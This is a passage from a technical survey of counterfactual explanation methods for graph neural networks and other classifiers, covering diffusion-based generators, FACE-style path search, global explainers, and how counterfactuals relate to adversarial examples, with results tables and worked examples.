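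D4Explainer ignores bond types and cannot change one atom into another, such as nitrogen into carbon. According to Bechtoldt and Bender, it also checks for a new label while the edges still have fractional weights, so the label may change when the weights are rounded. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of nodes, and Chen, Wu and colleagues name large graphs as a limitation.

### ICExplainer: a summary of the original graph

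Chen, He and colleagues argue in *Generating In-Distribution Counterfactual Explanation for Graph Neural Networks* (AAAI 2026) that CLEAR and D4Explainer do not always learn the data distribution accurately. Their alternative, ICExplainer, keeps D4Explainer's diffusion process but also trains a VAE-style encoder that compresses the original graph into a latent vector Z. The denoising network receives Z as an extra input.

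Z gives the network a summary of the original graph, so it doesn't have to infer the original from a very noisy graph alone. The paper describes Z as capturing the true distribution of the input graphs, but the encoder computes Z from one graph, so Z is better understood as a description of that graph.

The loss has one term for restoring the graph, one for training the encoder, and one, weighted by λ, for reaching the new label. The table gives the results Chen, He and colleagues report for both methods. "Edges changed" is the number of edits divided by the size of the original graph, and the MMD is summed over the same three statistics as before.

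| Dataset | D4Explainer: validity | Edges changed | MMD | ICExplainer: validity | Edges changed | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Circles | 91% | 11% | 0.140 | 98% | 7% | 0.084 |
| Tree-Grid | 88% | 27% | 0.218 | 94% | 8% | 0.161 |
| BA-2Motifs | 79% | 20% | 0.101 | 94% | 11% | 0.081 |
| MUTAG | 68% | 10% | 0.231 | 84% | 5% | 0.163 |

ICExplainer is better on every measure here. However, its lower MMD may partly reflect its smaller number of edits, because MMD compares the counterfactuals with the original graphs, and a method that changed nothing would score zero. A fairer test of realism would compare counterfactuals with the same number of edits.

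ICExplainer also shows how pushing for a new label can make counterfactual graphs less realistic. Raising λ gives more weight to changing the label, but on BA-2Motifs, raising it too far made the results worse. Chen, He and colleagues suggest that the network then edits graphs so aggressively that they fall outside the data distribution, where the target model becomes unpredictable. They motivate their method partly with valence rules, but ICExplainer edits only edges and has no bond types. They leave changes to features for future work.

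### GDCE-I: diffusion over atoms and bonds

GDCE-I, which Bechtoldt and Bender published in August 2026, represents each atom by its element and each pair of atoms by one of five bond values. Its diffusion process randomly changes both. A counterfactual can therefore replace an atom, add or delete a bond, or turn a single bond into a double one.

The first stage trains a diffusion model, based on the existing graph generator DiGress, on the dataset. The network receives a noisy graph and a label, and predicts the original type of every atom and bond. The labels can come from the target model's own predictions, so that the generator learns what the target model associates with each class.

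To remove one step of noise, GDCE-I needs the probability of each type one step earlier. For a single atom or bond, this is

p(earlier type) = sum over k of q(earlier type | current type, original type k) × p(original type k)

The known noise process gives the factor q, and the network predicts p(original type k). GDCE-I then draws a type for each atom and bond separately.

**Guidance by the desired label.** During training, the program sometimes hides the label, so the network learns to make predictions both with and without it. GDCE-I exaggerates the difference between the two:

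guided prediction = prediction without label + s × (prediction with label − prediction without label)

If the network gives a double bond a probability of 0.20 without the label and 0.25 with it, then s = 3 gives a guided probability of 0.20 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.35. With s = 1, the guided probability is 0.25, the same as the prediction with the label.

**Separating chance from preference.** A diffusion model makes thousands of random draws, so running it again with a new label would normally produce an unrelated molecule. GDCE-I avoids this by saving the randomness and using it again. It relies on the Gumbel-max trick, which draws a type k with probability pₖ by choosing the largest value of

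log pₖ + gₖ, where gₖ = −log(−log uₖ)

and each uₖ is a random number between 0 and 1. The label affects only pₖ, and all the chance is in gₖ.

**Recording the noise.** GDCE-I first adds noise to the original graph step by step, and saves every noisy version. It then works backwards. At each step it calculates the probabilities under the original label, and constructs values of g that make the trick choose exactly the type in the saved graph. For the saved type, it sets the sum log p + g to a random value M. For every other type k, it draws fresh Gumbel noise γₖ and sets the sum to

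−log(e^−(log pₖ + γₖ) + e^−M)

This is always less than M, so the saved type wins. Subtracting log p from each sum gives the noise to store.

Here is one such step for one pair of atoms, leaving out triple and aromatic bonds. Suppose the saved graph has a single bond, and the probabilities under the original label are 0.20 for no bond, 0.70 for a single bond and 0.10 for a double bond. The random draws are M = 0.5, γ = 1.2 for no bond and γ = 2.0 for a double bond. For the double bond, log p is −2.30 and log p + γ is −0.30, so the formula gives −log(e^0.30 + e^−0.5) = −0.67. Subtracting log p gives the stored noise, −0.67 + 2.30 = 1.63.

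| | No bond | Single | Double | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored noise g | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.63 | |
| p under the original label | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | |
| log p + g | −0.75 | 0.50 | −0.67 | Single |
| p under a new label, small shift | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | |
| log p + g | −0.34 | 0.16 | 0.02 | Single |
| p under a new label, larger shift | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | |
| log p + g | −1.44 | 0.16 | 0.71 | Double |

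With the original label, the stored noise reproduces the single bond. A small shift toward the double bond does not change it, but a larger shift does. After the larger shift, a single bond is still the most probable type, but the stored noise produces a double bond. Across a whole molecule, most atoms and bonds should stay the same, and changes should occur where the new label makes a large difference.

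**Replaying with a growing budget.** The budget τ is the number of noise steps that GDCE-I replays:

1. Start with a small τ, and take the saved graph from τ steps into the noise process.
2. Remove the noise step by step, using the stored g but the new label.
3. If the target model gives the result the new label, return it. Otherwise, increase τ and try again.
4. If no budget works, report a failure.

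With a small budget, the method starts from an almost intact graph, so it can change little. Bechtoldt and Bender confirm that smaller budgets led to smaller edits on average. But τ counts noise steps rather than edits, so the first counterfactual found may not be the nearest.

### What recording the noise achieved

Bechtoldt and Bender compared GDCE-I with two simpler versions on Mutagenicity. One draws fresh noise during the replay, and the other stores random noise without adjusting it to reproduce the original graph.

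| Version | Validity | Edge edits, as a share of original edges | New label and valid molecule | Median budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise | 100% | 33% | 80% | 11 |
| Stored, not adjusted | 99.6% | 41% | 83% | 36 |
| GDCE-I | 97% | 34% | 82% | 51 |

For the same budget, GDCE-I made smaller edits than the other two methods. But it needed a larger budget to change the label, and the advantage disappeared in the final results. Bechtoldt and Bender describe the choice among the three as a trade-off rather than ranking them. Most of GDCE-I's performance seems to come from the diffusion model itself, with its atom and bond types, and the exact reconstruction adds little on these measures.

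Stronger guidance made the counterfactuals less realistic. Raising the guidance strength s from 1 to 3 to 5 increased validity from 74% to 97% to 99.8%, but among the counterfactuals that changed the label, the share that RDKit accepted fell from 85% to 84% to 78%. Bechtoldt and Bender chose s = 3 as the best compromise.

Individual examples show why the larger set of edits is useful. In one mutagenic molecule, GDCE-I replaced an NO₂ group with SO₂. In the Benzene dataset, where molecules are labelled by whether they contain a benzene ring, it often replaced a carbon in the ring with a nitrogen. About 75% of its successful counterfactuals in that dataset neither added nor deleted edges, so an explainer limited to a binary matrix could not have produced them.

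However, GDCE-I learns valence rules from examples and does not enforce them, so some of its counterfactuals are invalid molecules. Of the counterfactuals for 116 mutagenic molecules with an NO₂ group on a benzene ring, 72% were valid. MEG avoids this problem by considering only valid changes.

GDCE-I does not need the target model's gradients, but it needs a separate diffusion model for every dataset. Bechtoldt and Bender acknowledge this drawback, which mask-based explainers avoid, but do not give a training time. Memory is also a constraint. They removed graphs with more than 50 nodes, and for Twitter they cut the vocabulary from 1,323 words to 238 so the network would fit on their hardware.

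### When the learned distribution is wrong or too narrow

A generator is limited by its training data. Bechtoldt and Bender dropped elements that occurred 50 times or fewer, which removed 36 molecules containing phosphorus from the Benzene dataset. Their generator for this dataset therefore cannot propose a phosphorus atom, even when the resulting molecule would be sensible. If the target model responded strongly to phosphorus, these counterfactuals would not reveal it.

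A generator can also learn correlations in the data that the target model doesn't rely on. If NO₂ groups usually occur with a certain ring, a generator may remove both, and the user could conclude that the ring mattered to a model that uses only the NO₂ group. Undoing the changes one at a time would reveal the mistake, as it would for CLEAR's causal edits.

Researchers have answered these objections in different ways. Chen, He and colleagues treat an inaccurate distribution as a problem that a better model can solve. The RSGG-CE paper stresses that its generator can produce graphs that are not in the dataset, while some other methods only return existing examples. This does not make the new graphs realistic. Chen, Wu and colleagues accept that D4Explainer's explanations may miss causal relations or reinforce biases, and warn against relying on them alone.

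Bechtoldt and Bender limit their claim more clearly, and do not conclude that generators are better than simpler explainers in general. They expect a learned distribution to add overhead without any benefit on synthetic graphs with planted motifs, and they prefer masks when a good generator is unavailable or too hard to train. They also note that, even for molecules, properties such as how a drug binds to its target depend on three-dimensional shape, which these graphs leave out. So a counterfactual can pass every check on its atoms and bonds and still be only a hypothesis about how the real molecule would behave.

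## Searching a network of examples

FACE (Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations) selects its counterfactual from real examples by following a path through a graph that links them, whereas the generators in the previous section learn what realistic graphs look like. FACE works with any classifier that outputs probabilities, including models that aren't GNNs, and it needs no gradients.

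*FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons why the nearest counterfactual can be bad advice. It may be unlike anyone in the data, as when an insurer tells an applicant with a severe disability to do more sport. Or it may be realistic but hard to reach. A low-skilled mortgage applicant might be told to double her salary, which could be difficult without first gaining new skills. FACE therefore looks for a chain of small steps through regions where examples are common.

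### How FACE builds and searches the graph

FACE has three rules for linking examples. An ε-graph links two examples if the distance between them is at most ε. A k-nearest-neighbour graph links each example to the k examples closest to it. The density rule also uses a distance limit, but it estimates from the data how common examples are at the point halfway along each link. With this rule, the length of a link is

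length = −log(density at the halfway point) × distance between the examples

A link is therefore long if its ends are far apart or if few examples lie between them. The other two rules use the distance between the two examples as a measure of density instead of estimating density separately, because neighbours are closer together where data are plentiful.

Poyiadzi and colleagues used the logarithm in their first experiment, but the user can replace it with another function. The logarithm requires densities between 0 and 1, because a density above 1 would give a link a negative length, which the search cannot handle.

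The user can also forbid some changes by removing links. For example, FACE can leave out all links between people of different sexes, and an applicant who does not want to divorce can remove the links that would require it. The search then works as follows:

1. Mark an example as a target if the model gives it the desired label with enough confidence and it lies in a dense enough region.
2. Run Dijkstra's algorithm from the original example. This visits the other examples in order of their total path length from the start.
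3. Return the first target it reaches, together with the path.

### Five loan applicants

Suppose a lender refuses applicant S, and the data contain four other applicants. In suitable units, S is at (0, 0), A at (1, 0), B at (2, 0), C at (0, 1.5) and D at (3, 0). The model's approval probabilities are 0.3 for A, 0.6 for B, 0.8 for C and 0.9 for D. If FACE requires a probability of at least 0.75, only C and D are targets. A distance limit of 1.5 allows four links between applicants. The densities are invented for this example.

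| Link | Distance | Density halfway | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to C | 1.5 | 0.05 | 4.49 |
| S to A | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| A to B | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| B to D | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.92 |

C is the nearest counterfactual in a straight line, at a distance of 1.5 compared with 3 for D. But Dijkstra's algorithm finds paths of length 0.69 to A, 1.20 to B and 2.12 to D, while the only route to C has a length of 4.49. FACE therefore returns D, with A and B as intermediate steps. It would return C only if the density between S and C were above about 0.24.

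The distance limit also affects the explanation. If it were below 1, there would be no links and no explanation. If it were 3, S and D would have a direct link. The midpoint of this link is also the midpoint between A and B, where the density is 0.60, so the link's length is 3 × 0.51 = 1.53. This is shorter than the path through A and B, so FACE could return the whole change as a single jump. The formula uses the density at only one point on each link, however long the link is.

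Poyiadzi and colleagues found similar sensitivity on a toy dataset. FACE found no counterfactual with two neighbours and a distance limit of 0.25, what they call a "good" one with four neighbours and a limit of 0.35, and a "bad" one with ten neighbours and a limit of 0.80. Their only other test used images of handwritten digits rather than records of people, and FACE connected two zeros to eights through a series of real images.

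### Other people's records

FACE can only return an example already in the data, so a different sample may lead to different advice. In *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse*, Small, Clark and colleagues (2023) point out that a small distance limit leaves people in sparse regions without links. Someone from a group with few records may therefore get no explanation.

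Storing the graph can also take a lot of memory. Valero-Leal, Larrañaga and Bielza (2025), in *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning*, estimate that 100,000 examples would need close to 80 gigabytes, because memory grows with the square of the number of examples. This figure fits a table that stores eight bytes for every pair. A graph that links each example to its 50 nearest neighbours has at most 5 million links and needs far less memory. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest using a random sample of the data to save time, but this leaves fewer examples to build paths from.

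A more basic objection is that a path through other people's records may not be one that a single person can take. Most such datasets record each person only once, so a chain of applicants with steadily rising incomes shows that people with each income exist, but not that anyone moved from one income to the next. Removing links rules out impossible steps only if someone thinks of them in advance. Testing the paths properly would require records that follow the same people over time, and Poyiadzi and colleagues leave comparing the paths with real changes to future work.

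### Local graphs and planned paths

Small and colleagues designed LocalFACE to use less of the data. It first moves from the original example toward nearby examples with a higher probability of the desired label, until it reaches a counterfactual. It then builds a small graph from examples that lie in roughly the right direction and in dense regions. Finally, it runs Dijkstra's algorithm on this graph.

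LocalFACE was tested on a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) that predicts whether a patient is ready to leave intensive care. LocalFACE found a path for all 2,806 test patients, in about 0.45 seconds each. In the three cases described in detail, it used 1.3% to 5.2% of the training data. This exposes fewer records, but the search still queries an index of the whole dataset, so someone has to hold all the data.

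One of these cases illustrates the objection about other people's records. Clinicians had successfully discharged a patient who the model had predicted was not ready. LocalFACE's path included a shorter stay in intensive care, which Small and colleagues acknowledge is not actionable, since nobody can undo days already spent there. The path also briefly put the patient back on a breathing tube at the sixth step. They argue that it could still help a clinician think about why the model disagrees. This use is reasonable, but it treats the path as an explanation of the model rather than a treatment plan.

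Valero-Leal and colleagues do away with the graph of examples. Their method, DAACE, estimates the data's density and then searches the whole space for a path made of a few straight lines. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate solutions, looks for the path with the lowest total −log density along its length. The best paths usually needed only one bend. The intermediate points are not real people's records, which helps with privacy.

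The comparison used 15 datasets with known densities, created by resampling real ones. DAACE's paths were significantly better than FACE's by the density measure, even when FACE had the true densities and DAACE had to learn them. BayesACE is a version that estimates density with a Bayesian network (a diagram of which variables depend on which). It is easier to inspect, but it was not significantly better than FACE overall. It did better when the penalty for low density was small and worse when the penalty was large.

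FACE's graph had only 1,000 examples per dataset in this comparison, so a larger sample might have narrowed DAACE's lead. DAACE also searches directly for paths that score low on the measure used to judge them. That measure is based on the assumption that dense regions are easy to cross, so the objection about other people's records still applies to paths with better scores.

The same problem affects the main application, which is finding ways for 3,142 US counties to improve their environmental quality. For urban counties, BayesACE's proposals improved air, water, land and infrastructure but slightly worsened a sociodemographic index that includes housing. This is a useful warning about a possible trade-off, but it is based on differences between counties, not on what happened to any county after a policy change.

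### Finding an image by its scene graph

Dimitriou and colleagues (2024) also choose counterfactuals from real examples, but they compare images by their scene graphs. A scene graph has a node for each object in an image and an edge for each relation, such as "person – riding – horse". The distance between two images is the graph edit distance, the smallest number of edits that turns one scene graph into the other. The method retrieves the closest image that the classifier labels differently.

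Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "bedroom", and the closest image with another label shows a living room with a sofa in place of the bed. The explanation is then one edit, from "bed" to "sofa", which is much easier to read than a list of changed pixels.

However, the classifier takes pixels as input, not the scene graph. The two photographs may also differ in lighting or camera angle, which the graph leaves out, and one of these differences may have changed the label. The edit describes how the images differ in content, but further tests would be needed to show whether the classifier relies on the bed.

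### GCFExplainer: a map of possible graphs

FACE and the scene-graph method explain one prediction at a time, which produces too many explanations to read when there are thousands of predictions. *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, Kosan and colleagues, 2023) introduces GCFExplainer, which looks for a small set of counterfactual graphs that explains as many inputs as possible. It starts with all the graphs that the target model places in an undesired class, such as mutagenic molecules, and returns, for example, ten graphs from the desired class.

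Two measures describe how good such a set is. Both use the graph edit distance, where an edit can add or delete an edge or node, or change a node's label:

distance = number of edits / (total number of nodes and edges in the two graphs)

coverage = share of input graphs within distance θ of at least one counterfactual in the set

cost = median, over all input graphs, of the distance to the nearest counterfactual in the set

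In the main comparison, θ is 0.1. An average Mutagenicity molecule has about 30 nodes and 31 edges, so a counterfactual of similar size can differ from it by 12 edits and still count as close.

GCFExplainer's map, in which neighbouring graphs differ by one edit, is far too large to store, so the method works out only the neighbours it needs during a random walk:

1. Start at a random input graph.
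2. At each step, move to a neighbour, with a probability proportional to its importance multiplied by the number of earlier visits to it.
3. With a probability of 10%, jump back to an input graph instead, favouring those that few counterfactuals cover so far.
4. After 50,000 steps, keep the counterfactuals that the walk visited most often.
5. From these, choose the one that covers the most inputs, then the one that covers the most of the remaining inputs, and so on.

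A graph's importance is high if the target model gives it the desired label with high probability and if it covers many inputs, especially ones that the current candidates miss. The walk's chance of moving to a graph is proportional to this importance, multiplied by the number of past visits if the graph is a counterfactual. Suppose the walk can move to one of two counterfactuals with importances of 0.2 and 0.3, which it has visited six times and twice. The products are 1.2 and 0.6, so it moves to the less important graph with a probability of two thirds. Favoring frequently visited counterfactuals concentrates the visits on a few graphs in each part of the map, which helps make the candidates different from each other.

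The last step also avoids duplicates. Suppose there are ten inputs. Candidate P covers six of them, Q covers five but only one that P misses, and R covers three, all of which P misses. GCFExplainer chooses P and then R, which together cover 90% of the inputs. Finding the best possible set is NP-hard, but this greedy choice always achieves at least 63% of the best coverage available from the candidates.

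Huang and colleagues compared GCFExplainer with RCExplainer and CF². They applied the same greedy choice to the counterfactuals these methods produced. They also tried choosing ten real graphs from the desired class, much as FACE chooses real examples.

| Dataset | Coverage: real graphs | RCExplainer | GCFExplainer | Cost: RCExplainer | GCFExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 16.5% | 15.2% | 27.9% | 0.1370 | 0.1281 |
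| Mutagenicity | 29.0% | 32.0% | 37.1% | 0.1290 | 0.1135 |
| AIDS | 0.4% | 9.0% | 14.7% | 0.1531 | 0.1516 |
| Proteins | 8.5% | 8.7% | 10.9% | 0.2283 | 0.1856 |

The paper, which first appeared in 2022, reports a 46.9% gain in coverage and a 9.5% reduction in cost over RCExplainer, both averages of the relative changes on the four datasets. The gain in coverage was 83% on NCI1 but only 16% on Mutagenicity, and ten counterfactuals still left 63% to 89% of the inputs uncovered. RCExplainer was also at a disadvantage because it can only delete edges and chooses them for each graph separately.

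Huang and colleagues also tested the parts of the walk. Ignoring earlier visits lowered coverage by about 2 to 3 percentage points, while ignoring importance lowered it by 4 to 15 points, so most of the benefit comes from steering the walk toward useful graphs.

In an example from the AIDS dataset, one counterfactual covers four similar molecules that the model classifies as inactive against HIV. The counterfactual contains an aldehyde, a group in which a carbon atom is bonded to oxygen and to only one other carbon. Other methods explain each molecule separately, deleting different bonds in each with no obvious pattern. A global explanation should cover similar molecules together in this way, though this is a single chosen example.

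### Shared edits instead of shared graphs

A set of counterfactual graphs doesn't directly show the user what to change. *COMRECGC* (2025) points out that one counterfactual can require very different edits for different inputs. For example, replacing a hydrogen atom in formaldehyde with an OH group gives formic acid. If the model also rejected methanol, formic acid could be methanol's counterfactual too, but that would require removing two hydrogens and adding a double-bonded oxygen. *COMRECGC* therefore looks for a small set of changes that works for many inputs. Its reported coverage is similar to that of the best earlier global method, and sometimes higher.

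GlobalGCE, by Yinhan He, Wendy Zheng and colleagues, expresses the shared changes as rules that replace one subgraph with another. A rule for molecules might replace an NO₂ group wherever it occurs. Such a rule is easier to apply to a new molecule than a complete counterfactual graph, but it only helps with inputs that contain the subgraph it replaces.

### GCFX: generating the candidates

*GCFX* (Hu and Liu, 2026) keeps GCFExplainer's greedy choice but replaces the random walk with a generator. It encodes each graph twice, once with its own label and once with the desired label. It then replaces each node's embedding with the closest entry in a learned list of 1,024 vectors, which represent common local structures. A decoder turns the result into a graph, including its bond types. The training loss rewards the desired label, so GCFX probably needs the target model's gradients, as CLEAR does.

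Hu and Liu allowed 50 counterfactuals for each set of molecules and 20 for P5Motif, a synthetic dataset with planted motifs. GCFExplainer's coverage is therefore higher in their results than in its own paper.

| Dataset | GCFExplainer: coverage | Cost | GCFX: coverage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P5Motif | 33% | 0.13 | 41% | 0.11 |
| Mutagenicity | 53% | 0.15 | 60% | 0.19 |
| AIDS | 27% | 0.17 | 32% | 0.21 |
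| BBBP | 29% | 0.16 | 30% | 0.18 |

GCFX covered more inputs on every dataset, though by only one point on BBBP. On the three sets of molecules, its counterfactuals were also 13% to 27% further from the typical molecule.

The stronger argument for GCFX may be that its molecules are more realistic. In the examples Hu and Liu show, GCFExplainer produced a fluorine atom with four bonds and a carbon atom with six, while GCFX's molecules were chemically possible. They do not report how often either method breaks the valence rules. Huang and colleagues note that GCFExplainer can enforce such rules by leaving impossible molecules out of the map.

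### GCSGNN: training the classifier and its explanations together

All of these methods explain an existing classifier. *Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, He and Li, 2026) instead introduces GCSGNN, a new classifier trained together with a few counterfactual edits that should work for every graph. Each edit replaces some of the numbers in a graph's embedding with fixed, learned values. For example, an edit might set the second number to −1 and the fourth to 0.1, which would turn (0.2, 1.5, −0.3, 0.8) into (0.2, −1, −0.3, 0.1).

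A decoder then converts the new embedding into a graph, and the classifier labels this graph to check whether the edit worked. The training loss rewards correct classification, accurate decoding and edits that produce the desired label, among other aims.

The table compares GCSGNN with GCFExplainer on molecules. "Difference" is the squared difference between the original and counterfactual graphs' edges and features, so lower is better.

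| Dataset | GCSGNN: coverage | Difference | GCFExplainer: coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 80% | 16.3 | 3% | 8.1 |
| BZR_MD | 94% | 15.1 | 11% | 5.9 |
| MUTAG | 99.8% | 14.2 | 35% | 8.8 |

GCSGNN's measure of coverage has no distance limit, unlike GCFExplainer's. It counts an input as covered if any of the edits leads to a graph with the desired label, however different that graph is. A decoder that returned the same non-mutagenic molecule for every input would have a coverage of 100%. If the same rule applied to GCFExplainer, a single counterfactual would cover every input, so GCFExplainer's 3% coverage on AIDS suggests that it was still measured with GCFExplainer's distance limit.

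The choice of target model also favours GCSGNN. Zheng and colleagues applied the methods that explain existing models to a trained GCSGNN, which had learned to change its label in response to its own edits. Coverage fell most when they trained the classifier before the edits. They take this as evidence that joint training improves the explanations, but joint training can also raise coverage by making the classifier's label easier to change.

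A test on images of digits shows more clearly what the edits do. Zheng and colleagues turned each image into a graph with pixels as nodes, and GCSGNN learned to change zeros into ones. One edit added a vertical stroke through the middle of wide zeros and weakened the loop, while another almost erased the loop of narrow zeros. The changes are easy to recognise, and similar images changed in similar ways.

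A hospital or lender cannot use GCSGNN to explain a model it already uses. It would have to replace that model with GCSGNN. Zheng and colleagues do not compare GCSGNN's accuracy with that of a similar GNN trained only to classify.

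## Whether a counterfactual is faithful or only an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. For example, an image classifier labels a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. The same kind of search can produce adversarial examples and counterfactuals, because both are close to the original input and have a different label. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for finding the two are equivalent, and derives upper limits on the distance between the counterfactuals and adversarial examples they produce.

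This similarity leads to an argument against counterfactual explanations:

1. A counterfactual explains a prediction by showing a small change that flips the target model's label.
2. An adversarial example also shows a small change that flips the label.
3. Adversarial examples explain little, because they exploit accidents in how the model treats unfamiliar inputs.

If all three premises are true, flipping the label is not enough to make a counterfactual a good explanation. Defenders of counterfactuals can look for a further property that distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial examples. They can also reject the claim that adversarial examples explain little, since a model's accidental behavior is still part of its behavior.

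### What separates them

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the main difference is that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual's new label can be right or wrong. He imagines an image classifier that never makes a mistake. It has no adversarial examples, but it still has counterfactuals, such as a 9 that looks like the original 3.

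In BA-2Motifs, adding an edge across the five-node cycle turns it into a house. If the classifier then changes its label from "cycle" to "house", the new label is correct, so the edited graph is a counterfactual but not an adversarial example. If adding an edge far from the motif also changes the label to "house", the new label is wrong because the motif is still a cycle, so this counterfactual is also an adversarial example.

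According to Freiesleben, a smaller difference is how close the new input must be to the original. A counterfactual must be as close as possible, but an adversarial example only has to be close enough to work. In his example, a loan applicant receives a counterfactual that changes her sex along with other features, although the model ignores sex. A closer counterfactual would leave her sex unchanged, so the extra change wrongly makes sex look like a cause of the decision. By this strict definition, many outputs of graph explainers are not counterfactuals, because the explainers do not find the nearest graph. Freiesleben accepts that such outputs can still be useful explanations.

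He argues that the user's intent cannot distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples, because the same input can be used to deceive someone or to understand a model. An applicant might use a counterfactual to trick a lender, for instance by claiming to have two more pets than she has. A developer might use an adversarial example to understand a model and improve it.

Realism also fails to separate counterfactuals cleanly from adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but suggested that many adversarial examples describe impossible worlds. Kieran Browne and Ben Swift replied in 2020 that adversarial attacks are possible in the real world. Freiesleben adds that the dangerous adversarial examples are realistic inputs unlike any the model has seen.

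He also explains why searching for the nearest input with a new label so often finds a misclassified input. Training data cover a tiny part of a large input space, and examples from different classes are usually far apart. An input close to the original but with another label therefore probably lies where the model is unreliable. Graphs have the same problem, because a dataset like BA-2Motifs contains only a tiny fraction of the possible graphs.

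Misclassification is easy to check when a planted motif determines the true label, but much harder to check for most real graphs. If an explainer turns a mutagenic molecule into one that the target model classifies as non-mutagenic, a chemist would have to make and test the new molecule to find out whether that classification is correct.

### Testing whether a flip transfers

Bechtoldt and Bender, who developed the diffusion-based explainer GDCE-I, propose three criteria for a faithful counterfactual that do not mention the true label:

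1. The counterfactual is realistic, so it resembles the data and obeys rules such as valence.
2. Most realistic graphs close to the counterfactual also have the new label.
3. The change from the original graph produces a robust response, so that the counterfactual clearly crosses the decision boundary.

For a small graph, someone could test a simple version of the second criterion. A 25-node graph has 300 neighbours that differ from it by one edge. If the nearest counterfactual took two edits, at least two of its neighbours have the original label, because undoing either edit must restore that label. If the other 298 have the new label, the counterfactual belongs to a large region that the model labels the same way. If only 20 do, it is an isolated exception. Restricting the count to realistic neighbours would require a rule for deciding which graphs are realistic.

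Bechtoldt and Bender note that direct tests are not always possible, so they use a surrogate, a second model trained to imitate the target model's predictions. If the surrogate also gives the counterfactual the new label, the flip "transfers". The idea is that a flip should transfer if it is based on a general pattern, but not if it is caused by an accident of one model's weights.

This gives two scores:

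non-adversarial rate = (number of flips that transfer) / (number of flips)

non-adversarial flip rate = (number of flips that transfer) / (number of graphs tested)

Suppose an explainer flips the target model's label for 80 out of 100 graphs, and 40 of these flips transfer. Its non-adversarial rate is 40/80 = 0.5, and its non-adversarial flip rate is 40/100 = 0.4. Another explainer might flip the label for only 10 of the graphs, with all 10 flips transferring. Its non-adversarial rate would be 1.0 and its non-adversarial flip rate 0.1, so an explainer can have a high non-adversarial rate even if it usually fails.

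### Results on four datasets

Bechtoldt and Bender compared GDCE-I with five other explainers, using the same target model for all of them. One of the five is UCExplainer, a 2026 method from the team behind COMBINEX, which can edit edges, node features and bond types. They tested five samples of 100 graphs from each dataset, except PROTEINS, where they used all 174 test graphs once. In the tables, "transfer" is the non-adversarial rate and "both" is the non-adversarial flip rate.

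| Explainer | Mutagenicity: validity | Transfer | Both | Benzene: validity | Transfer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 62% | 82% | 51% | 57% | 97% | 55% |
| C2Explainer | 69% | 81% | 56% | 67% | 92% | 61% |
| XPlore | 92% | 64% | 59% | 67% | 89% | 60% |
| UCExplainer | 16% | 94% | 15% | 20% | 91% | 18% |
| D4Explainer | 14% | 96% | 13% | 29% | 100% | 29% |
| GDCE-I | 97% | 91% | 89% | 89% | 97% | 86% |
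| UCExplainer, with bond types | 26% | 72% | 19% | 56% | 91% | 51% |
| GDCE-I, with bond types | 77% | 82% | 63% | 95% | 99% | 94% |

The last two rows use a different target model, which can read bond types.

| Explainer | PROTEINS: validity | Transfer | Both | TWITTER: validity | Transfer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 76% | 96% | 73% | 19% | 67% | 13% |
| C2Explainer | 43% | 87% | 37% | 5% | 67% | 4% |
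| XPlore | 80% | 81% | 65% | 14% | 58% | 8% |
| UCExplainer | 24% | 93% | 22% | 53% | 89% | 47% |
| D4Explainer | 13% | 92% | 12% | 0% | – | 0% |
| GDCE-I | 85% | 88% | 75% | 99.6% | 96% | 95% |

XPlore's results show why transfer matters. On Mutagenicity its validity is almost as high as GDCE-I's, but more than a third of its flips don't transfer to the surrogate, which leaves it roughly level with C2Explainer. All four datasets have two classes, so a surrogate that guessed at random would confirm about half of the flips, which is not much less than the 58% confirmed for XPlore on TWITTER.

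D4Explainer has the opposite problem. All of its flips on Benzene transfer, but it flips only 29% of the graphs. Bechtoldt and Bender therefore recommend reading the two scores together.

GDCE-I has the highest non-adversarial flip rate on every dataset, but its developers ran these tests themselves. Its lead over CF² on PROTEINS is only three graphs. The surrogate test may also favor GDCE-I, because its generator and the surrogate both learn from the target model's labels and so may pick up the same patterns.

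The choice of target model also affects the comparison. On Mutagenicity, C2Explainer's validity was 98% with the classifier from its own paper but 69% with the shared classifier, while GDCE-I's rose from 91% to 97%.

For molecules, Bechtoldt and Bender also report how many counterfactuals flipped both models' predictions and passed the chemistry program RDKit's checks. On Mutagenicity, GDCE-I achieved this for 74% of graphs, and the next best explainer, CF², for 51%. On Benzene, GDCE-I scored 36%, followed by D4Explainer with 29%. CF²'s score on Mutagenicity is less impressive than it looks, because the method deletes about 60% of the bonds in an average molecule. Deleting bonds cannot push an atom over its valence limit, so a molecule in pieces can still pass. On Benzene, where deletions can break up aromatic rings in ways that RDKit rejects, CF² scored 0%.

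Stronger guidance toward the new label made GDCE-I's flips less likely to transfer. Raising the guidance strength from 1 to 3 lowered the non-adversarial rate on Mutagenicity from 94% to 91%, and raising it to 5 lowered the rate to 88% or 90% (the paper gives different figures in its text and table). The non-adversarial flip rate still rose from 70% to about 89% between strengths 1 and 3, because GDCE-I found many more counterfactuals.

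### Does transfer measure faithfulness?

A surrogate that imitated the target model perfectly would confirm every flip, including those caused by adversarial examples. The test can reject a counterfactual only when the two models differ, so the scores depend on how they differ. Bechtoldt and Bender do not report the surrogate's architecture or accuracy, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

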